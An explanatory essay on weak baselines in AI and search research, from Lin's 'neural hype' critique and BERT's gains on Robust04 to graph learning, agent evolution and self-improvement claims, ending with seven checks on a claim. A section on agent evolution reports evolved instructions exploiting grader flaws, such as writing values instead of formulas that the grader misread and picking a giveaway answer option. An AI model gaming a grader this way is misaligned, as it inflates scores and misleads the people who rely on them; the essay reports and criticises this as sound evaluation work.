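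Lin overstated what Armstrong and colleagues found when he wrote that they had dispelled the assumption that gains add up. According to Kharazmi and colleagues, the 2009 tests combined standard techniques in one search engine, and the gains added up on average, though not in every case. Kharazmi and colleagues then applied six newer techniques for making search results more varied to 71 rankings from TREC. A significant gain over a weak baseline was a poor predictor of a gain over a strong one, and some techniques made strong baselines worse. With better tuning, Akcay and colleagues later found additive gains in the same area.

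Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, properly tested both of Lin's claims. Lin co-wrote the paper, so the test was not independent, but they published their data. They searched eleven journals and conferences from 2005 to 2018, added a few papers from elsewhere, and found 109 with usable AP scores on Robust04.

In 36 of these papers (33%), the baseline scored below 0.258, the median entry in the original 2004 evaluation. In 65 (60%), even the best result fell below RM3 with Anserini's untuned default settings. Only six papers beat the best entry from 2004, and the highest score, 0.3686, was from 2009. Some of the papers were about speed or theory rather than high scores, so these shares somewhat overstate the failure.

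The same counts suggest that "neural hype" was too narrow a name for the problem, because weak baselines were common across the field. Of the 18 neural papers, 8 (44%) used a baseline below the 2004 median, as did 28 of the other 91 (31%). With so few neural papers, that difference could easily be due to chance.

For the second test, Yang and colleagues took five neural models from a public software library and used each to reorder the results of a tuned BM25+RM3 baseline. Each document's final score was a weighted average of the model's score and the baseline's, with the weight chosen on held-back queries. On the splits from Paper 2, the baseline had an AP of 0.3033, slightly above Lin's earlier figure because the software had improved. Four of the models scored between 0.2995 and 0.3051, which was not significantly different from the baseline. The fifth, DRMM, reached 0.3152, a significant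 improvement (p = 0.0032).

The DRMM paper reported a score of 0.279, against 0.255 for plain BM25, a gain of 0.024. Over the strong baseline, DRMM gained 0.012. The two set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that about half of the published gain adds to what a strong baseline already achieves.

One weakness of the experiment is that the library's versions of some neural models may have been poor, and Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these implementations. Andrew Yates and colleagues later reproduced the finding with more models and different software, which makes poor implementation a less likely explanation.

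Yang and colleagues suggested another explanation. DRMM mostly counts and weighs matching words, as BM25 does, whereas most of the other neural models try to match meanings. Perhaps a few hundred judged queries are too few to teach a network what words mean. If so, a network that had already learned about language from other data might do much better.

### What BERT changed

Google had released such a network, BERT, in October 2018, two months before Lin's article appeared. BERT is a language model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, which researchers can then adapt to a particular task with far fewer examples. In January 2019 Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho used it to rank passages in MS MARCO, a large collection built from real queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine. Each query scores 1/r, where r is the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top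 ten, and these scores are averaged. The best average rose from 0.281 to 0.359 in less than a week. BM25 scored 0.165, but the gain was over the best existing entry, so a weak baseline could not explain it.

Lin himself helped apply BERT to Robust04. News articles were too long for the model, so in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, Yang, Zhang and Lin (2019) used it to score each sentence. They then combined an article's three best sentence scores with its BM25+RM3 score. They also had no relevance judgments for single sentences, so they trained the model on social media posts that had been judged for relevance. AP rose from 0.3033 to 0.3278 on the splits from Paper 2, and from 0.2987 to 0.3244 on those from Paper 1. The first gain is about twice DRMM's over the same strong baseline.

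| Ranking method | AP on Robust04 |
|---|---|
| Median 2004 entry | 0.258 |
| Best neural model in Paper 2 | 0.272 |
| Tuned BM25+RM3 | 0.3033 |
| Tuned BM25+RM3 with DRMM | 0.3152 |
| Tuned BM25+RM3 with BERT | 0.3278 |
| Best 2004 entry | 0.333 |
| Highest published score (2009) | 0.3686 |

Judging by this table alone, Lin could have kept his position. BERT had not yet matched the best entry from 2004, and it was far below the 2009 record, which came from a paper on merging several rankings into one. But the gain was additive, the crude method had obvious room for improvement, and other teams were getting similar results. Dai and Callan (2019), in *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling*, found that BERT beat their baselines on Robust04 by about 10% on short keyword queries and by about 20% on full-sentence queries. BERT can use the small words in a sentence,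 which add little for a keyword method. In one of their examples, the word "where" in a query drew the model's attention to the word "in" in a document, which often precedes a place.

### What Lin took back

Lin published *The Neural Hype, Justified!* (2019) in December, in the same newsletter as his original article. He called the earlier piece a rant and wrote that he wanted "to publicly recant my heretical beliefs". Keyaki (2022), a search researcher at Hitotsubashi University, summarised the retraction for Japanese readers. He writes that Lin withdrew his doubt about neural ranking, accepted that BERT and its relatives had brought large and real improvements, and thanked Google for releasing the model. Keyaki also explains the criticism of weak baselines at some length, and does not say that Lin retracted it.

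BERT did not invalidate Lin's criticism. The two papers from 2018 did not use BERT, and in December 2019 they still showed no gains over a properly tuned baseline. The findings of the survey of 109 papers hold for the same reason.

Lin was right about the published evidence, but his doubts about the technology were out of date almost as soon as he published them. His evidence came from models that had to learn nearly everything from a small set of queries with relevance judgments. Pretraining removed that limit, and checking old baselines could not have revealed that it would. A weak baseline is a good reason to disbelieve a reported gain, but it is little evidence of how soon a real one will come.

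Lin's advice held up less well than his analysis. In the 2018 article, he proposed a "back to basics" programme that would redirect enthusiasm for neural networks into tuning older methods. He had calculated that BM25+RM3 would rise from 0.302 to 0.440 if an oracle supplied the best settings for every query, but nobody knew how to find those settings without the oracle. A researcher who followed his advice would have started on that problem just as BERT began to produce reproducible gains. The tuning was still useful, because Lin's strong baseline made BERT's gain on Robust04 easy to believe.

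### Weak baselines after BERT

Lin's group kept finding weak baselines in the new era. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) re-tested a well-known method that uses BERT to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match. The original paper had compared it with BM25 on five sets of questions, counting how often the top 20 passages contained an answer. They reproduced the neural method's scores almost exactly. But on all five sets, BM25 scored higher than the original paper had reported, by nearly seven points on average. On one set, TriviaQA, the neural method's lead fell from 11.9 points to 2.5.

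The neural method still won on four of the five sets, so the main claim held, but a secondary conclusion did not. The original authors had found no meaningful benefit from combining their method with BM25. Ma and colleagues found that the combination scored about three points higher than the best published results of the neural method alone. They suspected that the original study's weak BM25 explained the difference, but could not confirm it because the code for that part was not public. If they were right, the weak baseline had hidden the benefit of combining the two methods as well as inflating the neural method's gain.

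In *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025), Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues, again including Lin, examined a benchmark of long queries that take some reasoning to answer, such as finding the theorem that solves a given problem. The best neural model they tested, built for such queries, scored 36.9 out of 100, far ahead of any keyword method. Among the lower-scoring methods, the ranking depended on which version of BM25 was used. The benchmark's creators had used a variant that also applies the BM25 weighting to the words of the query, but they had barely documented this. In the new tests, that variant scored 14.8 and standard BM25 scored 13.7. BGE, a popular general-purpose neural model, scored 13.8, so it narrowly beat standard BM25 but lost to the variant.

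## Which claims of AI progress does the problem weaken, and how can a reader check them?

Weak baselines are still common, at least in graph learning, the one field with a recent count. Graph learning makes predictions about networks, such as the subject of each paper in a citation network or the properties of a molecule, treated as atoms joined by bonds. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an earlier paper.

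The two-thirds figure counts papers with at least one score that was too low. Of the individual results that Ritzert could compare, 16.8% had a better earlier score. The rate per paper is higher because papers contain many results. If the results were independent, a paper with six of them would have a 1 − 0.832⁶ = 67% chance of including at least one low score. Many of the low scores were far too low. In 38.5% of these cases, the method's best published score closed at least half of the gap between its reported score and the best score of any method on that dataset.

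The rates were lower on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a public leaderboard where authors can look up the best scores. The leaderboard may explain the difference, but the rates were also lower on another fairly recent benchmark, so the age of a dataset may matter too.

Ritzert's automatic comparison can make baselines look either weaker or stronger than they are. It matches methods by name, although two papers may use the same name for slightly different networks, and it sometimes mixes results from different test procedures. Ritzert also did not correct for the large number of comparisons, and the best of many published scores is partly luck. These problems make baselines look weaker. Nearly all the results the software extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of the results in ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand. It therefore probably missed some better scores, which would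 make baselines look stronger.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Many recent claims of progress concern agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and can use tools. In "agent evolution", the model stays fixed while a program repeatedly rewrites the text the model works from, such as its prompt or a set of written instructions called a skill, and keeps the versions that score higher. The baseline is the agent before any rewriting.

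In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined the largest gains on 12 benchmarks. For 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain of more than 3 points, they picked the evolved instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain and added only that sentence to the unimproved agent. The single sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

The sentence was often advice about the grader. On SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit spreadsheets, the grading software released with one of the methods did not calculate formulas, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. Telling OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to write values and never formulas raised its score from 35.3 to 75.2, slightly above the evolved agent's 73.7. On LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test, 85 of the 177 questions had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result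 could be proved, and the option stating this was always the right answer.

Zeng and colleagues call these "evaluation shortcuts". When they fixed the evaluations and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

On SpreadsheetBench, the shortcut amounts to a weak baseline. With GPT-5.6 Luna, repairing the grader raised the original agent's score from 35.3 to 69.4 but the evolved agent's only from 73.7 to 75.3. On LiveMathematicianBench, the evolved agent's score was wrong too. Evolution raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 38.9 to 68.4 on the full test, but both versions scored 54.6 on the questions without the giveaway option. A better baseline could have made the comparison fair, but only a better test could have measured mathematical ability.

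The study also found a weak baseline on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where the grading was not at fault. In some of the experiments, the starting agent kept only the last two steps of its history. Two methods that rewrite an agent's code raised scores by 16 to 32 points with the two stronger models, but changing only the history setting added 29 points in one run.

On HotpotQA, where an agent has to combine facts from several articles, 5.5 to 7.6 points of the gain were real. They remained after the repair because the agent had become better at finding the right articles. Zeng and colleagues chose each sentence after reading the evolved instructions, so their test shows that one sentence was enough, but they relied on the evolution to find it.

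Smaller gains are hard to tell from chance. In the main results of nine papers on agent evolution, the new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results came with an error estimate. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

N = 15.7 × s² / Δ²

runs of each method, where s is the standard deviation of a single run's score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks on a computer's command line, s is typically about 4.1 points, so a lead of 3.4 points takes about 23 runs. Most of the papers reported a single score and did not state the number of runs. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a table with one run per method picks out the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

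### Systems that get better at improving

In recursive self-improvement, a system is supposed to become better at making improvements, so the baseline is the earlier version of the improver, the part that proposes changes. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

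A fair comparison of two improvers starts both from the same system, because some systems are easier to improve than others. Suppose any improver adds 0.1 to the score of system A and 0.8 to the score of system B. If researchers observe the old improver on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good, although the two are equal. Choosing two systems with equal scores doesn't solve this, because A and B could both start from zero and still improve by different amounts.

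One of the four studies, on a system called MetaRSI, applied an updated improver and the original improver to separate copies of the same starting system. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9, so only the 2.3-point difference is evidence that the updated improver is better.

A missing comparison leaves a claim unproven but does not refute it. The audit's main sample includes only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. The audit also included 20 well-known works, most of them from outside that group, and only one of the eight that claimed a better improver made the full comparison. An AI assistant did the first round of coding and made a fair number of errors, but an independent coder went through the improver comparisons again.

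### Which claims need a baseline?

| Claim | Compared with | Effect of a weak baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Method A beats method B | Method B | Inflates the claim |
| Training is now N times as efficient | An older way of training | Inflates the claim |
| A system has become better at improving itself | The earlier improver | Inflates the claim |
| An agent solves 70% of a benchmark | A fixed test | None, though a faulty grader can inflate the score |
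| A computer-checked proof settles an open problem | Nothing | None |

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof against the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem is true regardless of how other methods would have done on the same problem, so weak baselines don't cast doubt on the result.

Weak baselines can cast doubt on the explanation for a result even when the result itself is valid. ShinkaEvolve is an elaborate system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs, for instance to find better bounds for mathematical problems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared it with sampling many programs from a language model, on nine problems and with a budget of $20 for each result. One form of simple sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on most of the problems. A valid bound is equally good whichever method found it, but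 these results give little reason to credit the elaborate search.

Claims about efficiency are harder to judge because the answer can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient in ten years. In small experiments, all the innovations it tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold over an LSTM. For models of the size common in 2023, it estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 350-fold. The estimate is therefore sensitive to how well researchers tuned the LSTM.

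A small re-test can understate how much an algorithm helps at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a tiny training run of 10¹⁵ operations and multiplies it by 1,000 in a run of 10²⁵. Testing it only at the small scale would miss nearly all of the gain.

### What happens when forecasters multiply speedups

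If three papers each claim to make training twice as fast, multiplying the claims gives a speedup of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which would cut the cost of an $8 million training run to $1 million. If the baselines were weak and each method really makes training only 1.1 times as fast, the combined speedup is 1.1³ ≈ 1.33, and the run costs about $6 million.

Even that assumes the gains combine. If all three techniques remove the same inefficiency, the total speedup stays at 1.1 and the run costs $7.3 million. These numbers are invented, but in one optimizer re-test, a claimed speedup of up to 2 shrank to about 1.1 on the largest model. Most new optimizers are also alternatives to one another, so their speedups would not multiply even if they were all real.

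*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, describes two more ways to overstate progress. Its writer has no experience of training language models, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. One way is to measure a speedup against a hasty first version. Adapting software to particular chips might make it 20 times as fast as such a version, but perhaps only 3 times as fast as one that engineers have worked on for months. The other way is to count the same progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and the share drops to 40%. If its engineers restore it to 60%, training becomes 1.5 times as fast. A forecaster who multiplies this by the full growth in chips double counts, because the company has only returned to its old level of use.

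Some forecasts use trends across models over time instead of multiplying the gains from individual papers, so weak baselines in those papers do not directly affect them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses estimates of one such trend, the amount of computation needed to reach a given capability. Almost all of them suggest that this amount falls several-fold each year. The estimates have other problems, however. Epoch AI notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some of them by a factor of nearly ten, and that better training data may account for most of the progress.

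### Seven checks on one claim

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. They use the example of SkillOpt-Lite, one of the methods that Zeng and colleagues tested. With the grader released alongside it, SkillOpt-Lite raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on SpreadsheetBench by 28.6 points, from 43.4 to 72.0.

1. Find the best score that anyone has reported for the baseline on the same test. Zeng and colleagues restored the benchmark's official way of grading, and the unimproved agent then scored 66.9. The evolved one scored 72.6, so the gain was only 5.7 points.

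2. Compare the tuning budgets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a model statement, in which every algorithm gets 30 validation runs and the final results come from separate data. SkillOpt-Lite had up to ten rounds of revision, each using 40 training tasks and 39 validation tasks, while the unimproved agent had no tuning at all. The final score should also come from tasks that played no part in the tuning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that reporting the best score seen during a search is too optimistic and can change the verdict on whether tuning helped. SkillOpt-Lite passes on this point, because its score comes from 281 separate test tasks.

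3. Check that both sides had the same model, data and computing power. Here they did on the test itself, where both agents used the same model and had the same limits on steps and time. Many studies fall short. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, only 33 of the 90 studies compared their system with an alternative that had the same budget.

4. Try the simplest alternative. With the original grader, the one sentence about formulas brought the unimproved agent to 69.1, which is 90% of the gain. For prediction tasks, Ellington and colleagues measure the same thing as

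   (simple method − trivial guess) / (published method − trivial guess).

The median over their 36 scientific tasks was 95.5%. In graph learning, the simplest alternative is a plain network that ignores the links between points. On the Cornell dataset, the best published score for such a network beat every other kind of method in 57.3% of the papers Ritzert examined.

5. Compare the gain with the noise. A single run of SkillOpt-Lite varies by about 1.8 points here, so chance explains neither the 28.6 points nor the 5.7. It often could elsewhere. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) looked at benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. Papers reported a median improvement of 0.28 on a five-point scale, which is about the size of the measurement error. A useful precaution is to test the unchanged system twice. When Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, did this with a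 model on 200 mathematics problems, it appeared to have learned 6 of them and forgotten 9, although nobody had trained it in between.

6. See whether the gain remains over a strong system, as BERT's did in search. With Kimi K3, the unimproved agent already scored 73.6 under the repaired grading, the highest of the six models tested. SkillOpt-Lite added 1.9 points, the smallest gain of the six.

7. Look for an independent rerun, preferably in a different setting. Chen found a configuration that made a language model 1.17 times as fast on one machine and 1.005 times as fast on another of the same type. For SkillOpt-Lite, Zeng and colleagues repeated the whole evolution with the repaired grader. It gained 5.8 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and nothing with GPT-5.6 Luna. The evolved instructions behind the 5.8 points avoided spreadsheet functions that the grading software could not calculate,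 so even this remainder may not reflect better work on spreadsheets.
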